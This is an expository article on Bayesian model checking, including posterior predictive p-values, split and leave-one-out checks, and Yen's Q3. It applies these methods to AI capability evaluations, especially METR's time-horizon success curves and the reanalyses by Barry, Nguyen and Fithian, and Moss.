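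Grünwald and van Ommen call their own experiment "very 'evilly chosen'", and the effect shrinks if the easy points have some noise. But they cite Rianne de Heide, who found similar overfitting in temperature records from Seattle airport and air pollution data from London. A trend line through a dozen time horizons has far fewer ways to overfit than 50 polynomials. The risk would be greater for an evaluator who tried dozens of task features as predictors in a suite where many tasks are trivial.

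A learning rate also weights every task's data equally. In the 20-task example, a rate of 1/8 might suit the unanimous tasks, but it would throw away information from the four tasks with mixed results. Jewson reviews several newer ways to set the rate, including some that aim to make 95% intervals contain the target value 95% of the time. He notes that a single rate can't generally achieve this for every parameter.

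In the longer 2014 version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen explain that SafeBayes picks a rate far below one only when the standard posterior has not concentrated as the model implies it should. They suggest that SafeBayes is therefore, loosely speaking, a prior predictive check. A very low rate would give an evaluator reason to distrust the candidates, but finding which assumption failed would require checks aimed at specific assumptions.

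## How far a predictive check can be trusted

In the 20-task example, a predictive check exposed a model that had beaten its first two rivals overwhelmingly on Bayes factors. But some predictive checks can't fail, however bad the model is. Suppose an analyst has 100 benchmark scores and models them as normally distributed around an unknown mean, with a standard deviation of 10. In fact half the scores are 0 and half are 100, so the model is hopeless. The analyst fits it with a flat prior and uses the average score, 50, as the discrepancy statistic. The replicated averages then have the distribution

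replicated average ~ Normal(mean 50, variance 10²/100 + 10²/100)

The first part of the variance is the remaining uncertainty about the mean, and the second is the noise in a fresh sample of 100. Half the replicated averages are above 50, so the p-value is exactly 1/2. It would be 1/2 for any other 100 scores, because fitting always centres the replicated averages on the observed average.

### Fitting and testing on the same data

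Critics trace this failure to using the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it. They want a p-value to be calibrated, meaning that if the model is true, every value between zero and one is equally likely. A p-value below 0.05 would then occur in 5% of datasets, but it never occurs when the statistic is the average score. Other statistics give posterior predictive p-values that vary between datasets but still tend to cluster around 1/2.

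*P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) describes a case in which this hides an obvious fault. The model says that measurements are normally distributed around zero with an unknown spread, and the statistic is the distance of their average from zero. Suppose four measurements are 9, 10, 10 and 11. An ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.00015, but the posterior predictive p-value, with a standard vague prior, is 0.117. The model fits values near 10 only if the spread is very large, and with so large a spread an average of 10 is unremarkable. With four measurements, the posterior predictive p-value never drops below about 0.12, however far from zero they lie.

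Dividing the average by the measurements' own standard deviation solves the problem here, but a suitable statistic is harder to find in complex models. Bayarri and Berger's repair instead removes the statistic's influence from the fit:

partial posterior ∝ prior × likelihood ÷ probability of the observed statistic, given the parameters

In Covington and Miller's (2025) example, simulating from this distribution gives the same answer as the t-test. They caution that the method may be hard to implement in many models.

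Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, worked out how severe the clustering is in large samples. One of their examples translates easily to evaluations. A model predicts scores from one feature of a task, such as its length. The analyst checks whether the scores also follow a second feature, such as the number of files involved, which has a correlation of ρ with the first. If the model is true, the p-value behaves like

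1 − Φ(τZ), with τ² = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)

where Z is a standard normal random number and Φ is the normal distribution function. A calibrated p-value would have τ = 1.

| Correlation between the two features | How often a true model gives a p-value below 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | about once in 100 billion datasets |

With a correlation of 0.99, a posterior predictive p-value of 0.25 is overwhelming evidence against the model, even though it looks harmless. Robins and colleagues compare reading such a p-value to hearing that the temperature is 30 degrees without knowing whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. In the large-sample cases they studied, a low p-value is, if anything, stronger evidence against the model than it appears to be, so passes deserve more suspicion than failures.

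### Gelman and Greenland on what the p-value is for

Gelman accepts that posterior predictive p-values can be far from uniformly distributed but doesn't regard this as a defect. *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values whose distributions are far from uniform* (Gelman, 2013) considers a single measurement whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. The true value has a vague prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100. The measurement is 500, five prior standard deviations from the prior mean, yet the posterior predictive p-value is 0.486. Recalibrating the p-value to be uniform under the prior changes it to 3 × 10⁻⁷. Gelman prefers 0.486 because the posterior, centred on 499.95, is a good estimate even though the prior was wrong.

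The epidemiologist Sander Greenland drew the opposite lesson from the same example in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. He thought a five-standard-deviation conflict suggests that someone miscoded or invented the data, or that the analyst has badly misunderstood the problem, and that the posterior check conceals this. Gelman replied that the p-value is a probability about future data and needn't be uniformly distributed. If it is 0.4, anyone who believes the model should expect the statistic to exceed its observed value in 40% of replications. Gelman also said that one could object to y² for using the data twice, because it multiplies y by itself. Greenland answered that the check does use y twice, first to build the predictive distribution and then to pick a point on it.

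Greenland and Gelman did not reach agreement on whether analysts should always report a prior-based or recalibrated check next to the posterior one. Greenland proposed that they should. Gelman thought this a good idea but not an obligation, because the right check depends on how people will use the model, for instance whether they will apply it to familiar groups or new ones.

Greenland's proposal takes an evaluator little effort. If a new AI system's time horizon is five standard deviations from the value expected from earlier systems, progress may have jumped, or someone may have entered seconds as minutes. The posterior could look reasonable in either case. Gelman is still right that a p-value stuck near 1/2 does no harm in itself, but citing it as evidence for the model is misleading.

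Gelman also describes a check that fails by his own standards. An analyst has 10 of an intended 1,000 observations, simulates the other 990 from the fitted model, and tests whether the completed dataset is skewed. The test will almost never detect skew, even if the 10 real observations are badly skewed, because the model generated 99% of the data. An evaluator could make the same mistake after using a statistical model to fill in results for benchmarks that a system was never run on.

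### Choosing the discrepancy statistic

How well a predictive check can detect a wrong model depends on how strongly its statistic correlates with the parameter estimates. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) describes the two extremes for large samples. If the statistic is perfectly correlated with the estimates, the p-value approaches 1/2 whether the model is right or wrong. If the statistic is independent of them, the p-value is calibrated.

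*Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) uses a simulation to show how much a posterior predictive check depends on the statistic being checked. The simulation fitted a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts in which the variance equals the mean, to counts with a mean of 2 and a variance of 402. A check on the average count almost never detected the excess variance, while a check on the average squared count almost always detected it when there was enough data.

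Many statistics fall in between. Robins and colleagues discuss a check on the lower tail of Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light. The fifth percentile of a normal distribution depends on its mean and spread, and the analyst has fitted both. By Robins and colleagues' formula, a test meant to reject a true model 5% of the time would do so only about 0.16% of the time.

When METR fits a success curve by maximum likelihood, the fitting makes the predicted number of passes equal the observed number, after weighting. It does the same for the average log length of the tasks passed, so checking either feature tells us little about whether the curve is right. Checking the variation between tasks of similar length is more informative, because the curve has no parameter that could match that variation.

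An analyst who tries many statistics will eventually find one that fails. If 20 independent, calibrated checks each have a 5% chance of rejecting a true model, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Tesso and Vehtari use a method that can combine the p-values even when they depend on one another. The analyst averages tan((0.5 − p)π) over the p-values. The combined p-value is the probability that a draw from a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, exceeds this average. If one check gives 0.01 and the other 19 give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.18. If the first check gives 0.0001 instead, the combined p-value is 0.002. The method assumes that each p-value is calibrated. Raw posterior predictive p-values are not, so they would make it too cautious.

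If finding a good statistic takes hard work, Bayarri and Berger would rather spend the time specifying an alternative model, which the analyst can then compare with the first by a Bayes factor. This is sensible when the analyst has an alternative in mind. A quick look at several intuitive features is still useful for finding an alternative model.

### Testing on data held back from the fit

Because the p-values cluster, an analyst might try to recalibrate them. Robins and colleagues suggest simulating many datasets from the fitted model, calculating a p-value for each, and seeing where the real one ranks. Hjort and colleagues propose a similar method that simulates from the prior. Moran and colleagues show that neither method makes an uninformative statistic useful. They apply both to a normal model with the average as the statistic, where the original p-value is always 1/2. The recalibrated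 p-value is uniform whether the data are normal or come from a Cauchy distribution, whose outliers are so extreme that the average doesn't converge as the sample grows, so it is no more informative than the original.

Li and Huggins and Moran and colleagues independently arrived at the same alternative, which works like this:

1. Split the data, for instance into two halves.
2. Fit the model to one half.
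3. Simulate replicated datasets the size of the other half.
4. Compare the statistic in the held-out half with its replicated values.

For the 100 scores, each either 0 or 100, the averages of two random halves typically differ by about 10 points, while the model predicts about 2. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the model in 84% of random splits. More data wouldn't make rejection certain, because the real and predicted differences shrink together. With very many scores, the rejection rate settles at about 70%. If the scores had varied less than the model assumed, the check would almost never have rejected it.

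Li and Huggins prove this more generally. For a wide class of statistics, in large samples, a split check is calibrated and is certain to detect a model that gets the statistic's average wrong. If the model gets the average right and only the variation wrong, the chance of detection can stay below one however large the dataset. For such cases they propose a divided check, in which the analyst cuts the data into many subsets, runs a split check on each, and tests whether the resulting p-values are uniform. For well-behaved models and N observations, they suggest slightly fewer than √N subsets. METR's 228 tasks would give about 14 subsets of 16 tasks, with eight for fitting and eight for testing. That is too little data for a method they recommend only for large datasets.

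Holding data back also helps catch overfitting. Moran and colleagues fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 observations, using priors that ranged from tight to very loose. With a loose prior, the model overfitted badly. The posterior predictive p-value stayed near 1/2 for every prior, while the held-out check rejected the overfitted versions. An evaluator who predicts success from dozens of task features could easily have the same problem.

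Analysts can choose which data to hold back in the same way as for held-out scores, and Li and Huggins likewise suggest splitting by date for medium- or long-term prediction. A split check leaves less data for fitting and testing, so it may miss faults that a well-chosen statistic would have revealed in the full dataset. For a trend fitted to a dozen time horizons, an even split leaves only six points for each. The p-value also depends on which split the analyst happened to make.

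### Checking every observation in turn

An analyst who can't spare half the data can leave out one observation at a time, as in leave-one-out scoring, and calculate for each observation yᵢ

uᵢ = Pr(new value ≤ yᵢ | all data except yᵢ)

Statisticians call this the leave-one-out probability integral transform, or LOO-PIT. If the model's predictions are well calibrated, the values of uᵢ should be spread evenly between zero and one. The predictions are too narrow if too many values fall near zero or one, and too wide if the values bunch in the middle.

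A pass-or-fail run has only two outcomes, so the analyst picks a random value within the range that the outcome covers. If the model gives a 30% chance of failure, a fail becomes a random number between 0 and 0.3 and a pass becomes one between 0.3 and 1. This check could miss the fault in the earlier 12-task example if it is applied to single runs, because about half the runs passed, as the model predicted. If the analyst instead leaves out one task at a time and uses its number of passes out of eight, the eight tasks whose runs all passed or all failed give values within 0.003 of zero or one.

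Tesso and Vehtari (March 2026) prove that LOO-PIT values are not independent. Each observation is left out of its own prediction but used in all the others. An unusually high observation raises the predictions for the rest and so lowers their LOO-PIT values, which makes the whole set look more even than independent values would. Standard tests of uniformity assume independence, so they reject too rarely.

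The correlation between any two values shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the combined effect depends on how the effective number of parameters compares with the number of observations. With thousands of observations and a few parameters, an analyst can ignore the effect. It is hard to ignore when a straight trend line with three parameters is fitted to 12 AI systems, because there is one parameter for every four systems. Tesso and Vehtari's new tests check each value separately and combine the results with the Cauchy method. In their simulations, they detected faults much more often than standard tests did.

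### Restrictive models get no credit

Even a calibrated check ignores how many outcomes a model ruled out before seeing the data. Suppose an evaluator sorts tasks into four bands by length. A general model allows any pattern of success rates across the bands, while a restrictive one requires the rates to fall from each band to the next. If the rates clearly fall this way in the data, the two models have almost the same posterior after fitting. They then produce almost the same replicated data and pass the same checks, although the restrictive model made a much riskier prediction.

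*How useful is posterior-predictive model assessment* (Haaf and Rouder, 2020) found this problem with leave-one-out scores and WAIC, a related criterion. When theories differ only in the restrictions they place on the same parameters, these methods give the restrictive theory no advantage even if the data are compatible with it, whereas a Bayes factor does. In the example with four bands, there are 24 possible orders. If the general model considers them equally plausible beforehand and the data leave almost no doubt that the order predicted by the restrictive model is correct, the Bayes factor for the restrictive model is close to 24.

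This objection, like Gronau and Wagenmakers' similar one to leave-one-out scores, matters little for forecasting but more when the restriction is itself the theory being tested. Even then, an evaluator who only wants to know whether success falls with length can use the general model, whose posterior gives that ordering a probability close to one.

Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2022), in *The Posterior Predictive Null*, offer a partial remedy. Their method tests whether data simulated from one fitted model would pass another model's check. They generated points in three clusters and fitted models with one, two, three and four clusters. All four models passed their own held-out checks, because wider clusters can compensate for having too few. Data simulated from the one- and two-cluster models failed the three-cluster model's check, but data from the three-cluster model passed the four-cluster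 model's check. The fourth cluster therefore added nothing detectable with this statistic, and an analyst who values simplicity could choose the three-cluster model.

This shows when extra flexibility is unnecessary, but unlike a Bayes factor, it doesn't measure the evidence for the simpler model. The result also holds only for the chosen statistic and the range of the data. Data generated by a steady trend might pass the check for an accelerating trend over the past few years, even though the two trends' forecasts are far apart by 2030.

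### With enough data, every model fails

A check can become more sensitive without becoming more useful. Suppose a success curve predicts a 50% pass rate for one-hour tasks and the true rate is 51%. If 51% of 100,000 independent runs pass, the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁰, so the curve fails the check over a trivial error. If the true rate is instead 70%, but the evaluator has only ten runs and seven pass, the p-value is 0.17, so the curve passes the check despite a serious error.

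Gelman doesn't want a test to reject a false model whose predictions fit the data. Li and Huggins suggest that the limited power of a single split check can be an advantage, since small departures from the model are almost inevitable. Greenland objected that a model that is false in some identifiable way will predict less well outside the data, and that analysts should want a warning. His objection applies more strongly to capability forecasts, which usually extend to longer tasks or later dates than any in the data. A fault that barely affects predictions within the task suite may cause larger errors in those forecasts.

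Bayarri and Berger give a rough way to convert a calibrated p-value into odds. If p is below about 0.37, the Bayes factor in favour of the model is at least −e × p × log p. At p = 0.05 this bound is 0.41, so the evidence against the model is at most about 2.5 to one. The conversion corrects an exaggerated impression of the evidence, but it does not measure the size of the model's error.

Zhang, Templin and Mintz (2022) measure the size of the misfit more directly in *A Model Comparison Approach to Posterior Predictive Model Checks in Bayesian Confirmatory Factor Analysis*. They study factor models, which explain many test results by a few underlying abilities and are closely related to the item response model. For each pair of test items, they simulate the correlation under the fitted model and under a model that places no restrictions on the correlations. Their measure is the largest gap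 between the two cumulative distributions, which is zero if the models agree completely and one if their predictions don't overlap. This shows which pairs of items the fitted model gets wrong and by how much.

An evaluator can also express the error in the units used for the decision, as the 20-task example did with the share of tasks solved at least once. For a success curve, the evaluator can add any missing feature the check revealed, refit the curve, and see by how many minutes the time horizon changes.

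## Evidence from METR's success curves

METR's success curve is the best-documented case of a capability model that analysts have both ranked against alternative models and checked against its own data. The analysts all used METR's tasks and runs, so readers can compare what they found and missed with each approach.

### Many curves, similar scores

In January 2026 an outside analyst compared the logistic curve with a Weibull curve, which comes from the study of how long patients or machine parts survive. It treats a task as a stretch of time during which the AI system may fail at any moment:

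p = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here t is the human time for the task, s sets how long the system typically lasts before failing, and k sets how the risk of failure changes during the task. For every system, k was below one, which means the risk falls as the task goes on. By BIC, the Weibull curve was better for seven AI systems and the logistic curve for another seven. Both curves have two parameters, so BIC penalizes them equally and the comparison depends only on how well they fit. The curves nearly coincide where success rates are between 20% and 80%. At 99.9% success, however, the Weibull horizon is at least ten times shorter than the logistic one, and the even split on BIC doesn't show which is more accurate.

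Alexander Barry, a statistician, ran a larger comparison of about a dozen curves for METR in March 2026. One capped the logistic curve at 99.5% success, and another gave every AI system the same slope β instead of its own. Others assumed no formula for the curve, such as an average of the pass rates on tasks within a factor of two in length. For each system and each family of tasks, Barry left out the system's results on that family, refitted the curve and scored its predictions of those results by squared error and log score.

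The shared-slope curve did best on both scores. Barry tried pulling the systems' slopes towards their average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, until all the slopes were equal. A separate slope for each system apparently adds more noise than information. The original logistic curve, the version with a ceiling, the Weibull curve and one of the formula-free methods scored about the same as each other.

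Curves with these similar scores gave different horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the system closest to the top of the task suite, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable curves, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Cotra quoted a much wider 95% interval for the same system, with an upper end about 12 times its lower end.

The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, in Barry's view. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

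### Failures on easy tasks

Barry also plotted the logistic curve against the observed success rates. AI systems occasionally failed very short tasks on which the curve predicts near-certain success.

Even a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve. A flatter curve drops below 80% sooner, which shortens the 80% horizon. If the curve must still match the system's good results on medium-length tasks, it also falls to 50% later, which lengthens the 50% horizon. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours that could bring that estimate back down.

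To measure the effect, Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes and refitted the curve. Although the altered results are strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to between 0.9 and 1. The predicted failure rate on one-minute tasks therefore fell from about one in 50 to about one in 400. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test.

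Neither ranking had revealed this fault. Every candidate in the BIC comparison had it, because the logistic and Weibull formulas both take the failure rate to zero as tasks get shorter. Barry's list included a curve without the fault, the one with a 99.5% ceiling, but it scored about the same as the original. The logistic curve avoids most of the penalty for failures on easy tasks by flattening, which barely lowers its score but distorts the horizon estimate.

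METR knew that its logistic curve was too rigid. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa explained for METR that a two-parameter curve can't fit high and low success rates separately, so a system that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Kwa thought a better choice would be a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, constrained never to rise as tasks get longer. METR had kept the logistic curve partly because it was easy to understand and because there were too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. It was also fast to fit, which mattered because METR needed around 300,000 fits, mostly for the error bars.

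### Runs that agree too often

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian took the logistic curve with a shared slope, which had ranked first in Barry's comparison, as their baseline. They first confirmed that it did better than METR's original on 11 of 12 held-out scores. Then they worked out what it implied about repeated runs.

The fitted curve gives each system a probability of passing each task. If the runs are independent, that probability also determines how often all of a system's runs on a task should have the same result. Over the whole dataset, the model predicts identical results for about 60% of system-task pairs, but the observed figure is 83%.

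The predicted share is as high as 60% because most tasks are far from most systems' horizons, where success is either very likely or very unlikely. At a 99% chance of success, eight runs all agree 92% of the time, compared with once in 128 tries at even odds. The gap between 60% and 83% is much too wide to be chance, because with thousands of pairs the predicted share has a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

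This is essentially a predictive check, much like the one that exposed the failing models in the 12-task and 20-task examples. It isn't strictly a posterior predictive check, because Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models by maximum likelihood, so the predictions leave out uncertainty about the parameters. With this much data and so large a gap, a full Bayesian version would almost certainly lead to the same conclusion.

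Barry's scores could not have revealed the problem, because a squared error or log score for individual runs depends only on the predicted chance of success. Two models with the same curve get the same score even if one treats eight runs as independent and the other treats them as copies of a single run. A Bayes factor uses the probability of all the runs together, so it can favor a model that gets the dependence right, but only if the analyst has included such a model in the comparison.

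One of Barry's candidate statistical models did allow runs to be correlated, but Barry fixed the correlation in advance at 0.1. With that correlation and a 50% chance of success, eight runs would all pass or all fail only about 5% of the time. METR reports that GPT-5 either always passed or always failed about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Simulating a few datasets from Barry's model would have shown that its correlation was much too low.

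### The flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian also checked the curve's shape. They sorted tasks into bins by how long they take humans, with each bin spanning a factor of four, and plotted every system's pass rate in each bin next to the fitted curve. The misfit was clearest for six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Their pass rates hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, while the logistic curve must fall throughout that range.

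The error bars on these plots are too narrow because they treat runs as independent, which the check on identical results had shown to be wrong. The six systems also don't provide six separate confirmations, because they all attempted the same tasks, and an odd selection of tasks could produce a flat stretch for all of them. *How to game the METR plot* describes a possible case of this, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task of two to four hours, and suggests that the subject matter may be the reason. There were only six such tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests.

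To find out whether the flat stretch was real, Nguyen and Fithian built two models that could represent it. Model 1 replaces the logarithm of human time with a function f that can bend but never turns down:

log odds of passing = α − β × f(log t)

Here α is the AI system's ability, and β and f are the same for all systems. METR had already tried splines, but they did no better than the shared-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate spline to each system. A shared spline uses all 26 systems' results to estimate its shape.

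Model 2 goes further and treats human time as an imperfect guide to difficulty:

difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The family and task effects are random amounts, zero on average, so a task can be harder or easier than others of its length. Model 2 also allows for correlation between repeated runs by drawing each system's actual chance of success on each task from a beta distribution centred on the predicted chance. The wider this distribution, the more strongly the runs are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, eight runs with a predicted 50% chance of success would all succeed or all fail 39% of the time, and would carry about as much information as 1.8 independent runs. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the correlation from the data instead of fixing it beforehand.

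Nguyen and Fithian then compared both models with the shared-slope curve on held-out data. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and scored it on the fifth. They used the log score, the Brier score and two scores that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, a fail on a task shorter than the horizon adds 0.8 points and a pass on a longer task adds 0.2. The total is lowest, on average, when the horizon is where the pass rate drops to 80%. For the 50% horizon, either mistake adds 0.5 points. They calculated each score with three weightings of tasks and families, for 12 scores in all.

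Models 1 and 2 both beat the shared-slope curve on all 12 scores. Because every score uses the same runs, this is much weaker evidence than 12 independent wins. For most individual systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

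Model 1 and Model 2 predicted results better on held-out families of tasks, so the flat stretch is probably not a quirk of a few families. The plots could not show this. The ranking by held-out score could confirm it only because someone had specified a model with a shared bend. METR's earlier rankings included separate splines, and a reader would have concluded from them that bending the curve didn't help.

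A tenfold rise in horizon from three minutes to 30 covers the same distance on METR's chart as a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the flat stretch makes the first rise much easier, because tasks in that range hardly get harder for an AI system as they get longer. Horizons in this range are also unstable, since a slight change in ability greatly shifts the point at which a nearly flat curve crosses 50%.

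### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean 80% success on one-hour tasks of middling difficulty or 80% success averaged over all one-hour tasks. Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, which a system passes 99%, 80% and 20% of the time. Its success rate is 80% on the middle kind but only 66% on average, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. The system's 80% horizon is therefore one hour under the first definition and shorter under the second.

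Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calls these the typical and the marginal horizon. Moss fitted a Bayesian item response model to METR's data, mainly to compare four shapes for the trend over time, and found that tasks of equal length varied very widely in difficulty. In this model, the two horizons are identical at 50% success but far apart at 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and that METR had therefore overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold.

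A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. When METR fits its curve, the data near one hour include every run of every task of about that length, hard or easy. METR never calculates the average difficulty for a given length, so it can't produce a typical horizon. For the newest system in Moss's analysis, the typical horizon was about 110 minutes, METR's was 42 and Moss's marginal estimate was 5. Moss conceded that calling METR's figure typical was wrong, but doubted that it was marginal either, since METR doesn't explicitly average over differences in difficulty.

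METR made the stronger argument in this exchange, because a curve fitted directly to passes and fails estimates the average success rate at each task length whether or not the model includes a term for difficulty. The estimate may still be poor. For instance, failures on easy tasks lower the logistic curve's 80% horizon.

Barry's separate Bayesian model also estimated the marginal horizon, but its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's, whereas Moss's was about an eighth of METR's. Barry guessed that Moss's estimate was so low because Moss had mistaken errors in the task lengths for differences in difficulty. Many of the lengths are expert estimates, including roughly 25 of the 30 longest. If an expert says a task takes one hour and it really takes five, it will look like an unusually hard one-hour task. Barry's model calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed.

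If a system's marginal 80% horizon is five minutes, it should fail more than a fifth of the time on somewhat longer tasks. Anyone with the data can run this predictive check by counting the failures. Nguyen and Fithian's score for the 80% horizon makes the same comparison on held-out tasks, so researchers could use it to choose between horizons of 5 and 42 minutes without settling which theory of difficulty is right.

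### Noise in the human times

The success curve treats each task's human time as exactly known. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of about four.

Errors like these flatten the curve, because they scatter easy tasks among the long ones and hard tasks among the short ones. Some of the tasks listed as longest are also there because their times were overestimated, so a strong system that passes them gets credit for longer work than it did. The errors therefore tend to raise the 50% horizon for the best systems and lower the 80% horizon for all systems.

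Barry estimated the size of this effect with a method called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds further random errors to the human times, refits the curve and records how the horizon changes as the errors grow. The analyst then follows the relationship backwards to guess the horizon with no errors at all. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons were approximately:

| Curve | As measured | After correction |
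|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |

The correction brings the curves much closer together, so part of their disagreement may have come from how noise affects each one. The correction was smallest for the shared-slope curve, which had ranked first. But the corrected figures are very uncertain. When Barry doubled the noise, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. For the best systems, Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere between zero and 60%. A cruder test, which capped every task's length at eight hours, lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

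SIMEX also requires a model of the errors, and Barry assumed that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Moss had suggested a Weibull distribution for human times instead. Korenblit, a data science student, tested both on the individual timings. On a logarithmic scale, the observed errors have a long tail on the slow side, which a Weibull distribution can't match because its long tail is on the fast side whatever its parameters. This mismatch explains why the Weibull had the worst leave-one-out score, at −1,219, compared with −1,165 for Barry's assumption and −1,098 for a distribution with heavier tails. Korenblit also refitted the success model with larger errors for the expert estimates, and the results barely changed.

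Another choice moves horizons in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of successful human attempts. Kwa explained for METR that it excludes failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, the estimated task lengths increased and the AI systems' horizons rose by 28–47%.

### Why the trend barely moved

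These faults can change a single system's horizon by half or more, but ErnestScribbler found that the long-run doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

One reason is that the data cover a wide range. Horizons grow from perhaps three seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is almost 14 doublings. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon to 7.6 hours removes about two thirds of one doubling, or 5% of the total. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor has no effect on the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

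The flat stretch might have been more serious, since it distorts the scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's horizons with Model 2's abilities, the α values, which don't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. After stretching and shifting the abilities to fit the horizons as closely as possible, they found the two almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. Some of that agreement is to be expected because both quantities rise so steeply. But the abilities also lie visibly closer to METR's horizons than Model 2's own horizons do.

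Nguyen and Fithian explain that each system's estimated ability depends on its results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch covers only part of it. The logistic curve's straight line was close enough overall to place the systems correctly relative to each other, even where it gave the wrong number of minutes. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of growing ability than of task length. Nguyen and Fithian say the agreement would not have held if the relationship had been further from a straight line.

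The recent trend is less certain than the long one because it contains fewer doublings and the corrections mostly affect the newest systems. The time horizon rose from 110 minutes for o3 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 2.7 doublings. The noise correction reduces this to about 2.1, which would make progress between those two systems nearly a quarter slower. Barry found that noise had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction would lower the newest points and leave the earlier ones largely unchanged. That could change whether the last few points show progress accelerating.

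ErnestScribbler could not test for another possible error. If METR assigned its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are relative to the easy ones, and the estimated doubling time could be wrong. A better curve or score can't correct for this, because the public data don't show who attempted which task. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for those records.

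## Evidence on whether one ability number is enough

METR's success curves and most capability indices summarise an AI system's ability in one number, which people then use to compare systems on many kinds of task. This works only if the number captures everything that a system's results on some test items reveal about its results on others. Psychometricians call this assumption local independence. For a system with ability θ and results x₁ to xₙ on n items, it means that

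Pr(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = Pr(x₁ | θ) × … × Pr(xₙ | θ)

Results on two items usually go together, because strong systems tend to pass both and weak ones tend to fail both. Under local independence, this correlation disappears among systems of equal ability. (The repeated runs in METR's data broke a similar assumption about a single task.)

Suppose two items both require reading a scanned table. Among systems with the same overall ability, half read tables well and pass each item 80% of the time, while the other half read them badly and pass each item 20% of the time. Each item has a pass rate of 50% in this group, so local independence implies that 25% of the systems pass both, but 34% do. An item response model that assumes local independence could match both pass rates exactly and still underestimate how many systems pass both items.

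### Checking pairs of items

In 1984 the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed a statistic called Q3 for finding such pairs. The analyst fits the model and subtracts each predicted probability of passing from the actual result, which is one for a pass and zero for a fail. If the model gave a system a 60% chance, the residual is 0.4 for a pass and −0.6 for a fail. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all the systems:

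dᵢ = xᵢ − Pr(xᵢ = 1 | θ)

Q3ᵢⱼ = correlation of dᵢ and dⱼ

For the two table-reading items, Q3 within the group is 0.36. Many analysts treat values above 0.2 as a problem. If a system has even odds of passing each of two items, a Q3 of 0.2 means that it has a 60% chance of passing one when it has passed the other.

Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen’s Q3*, found that published thresholds for Q3 ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, mostly with little justification. Their simulations showed that no single threshold suits every test, because the Q3 values that arise by chance depend on the numbers of items and test-takers. They recommend simulating many datasets from the fitted model and recording the largest Q3 between any two items in each dataset. If the largest Q3 in the real data is above the 99th percentile of these recorded values, chance is an unlikely explanation.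 This is almost a posterior predictive check, except that every simulation uses the same best-fitting parameters.

They also advise judging each Q3 relative to the average over all pairs, which is slightly negative even when the model is correct because the analyst estimates ability from the same answers. In the simplest item response model, where every item has the same discrimination, the best-fitting ability makes the predicted number of passes equal the actual number, so each system's residuals add up to zero. If the residuals are equally variable across items, the average Q3 for n items is exactly −1/(n − 1), however strongly some of the items depend on each other. This model would therefore always pass a posterior predictive check that used the average as its discrepancy statistic.

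### Five benchmarks, one at a time

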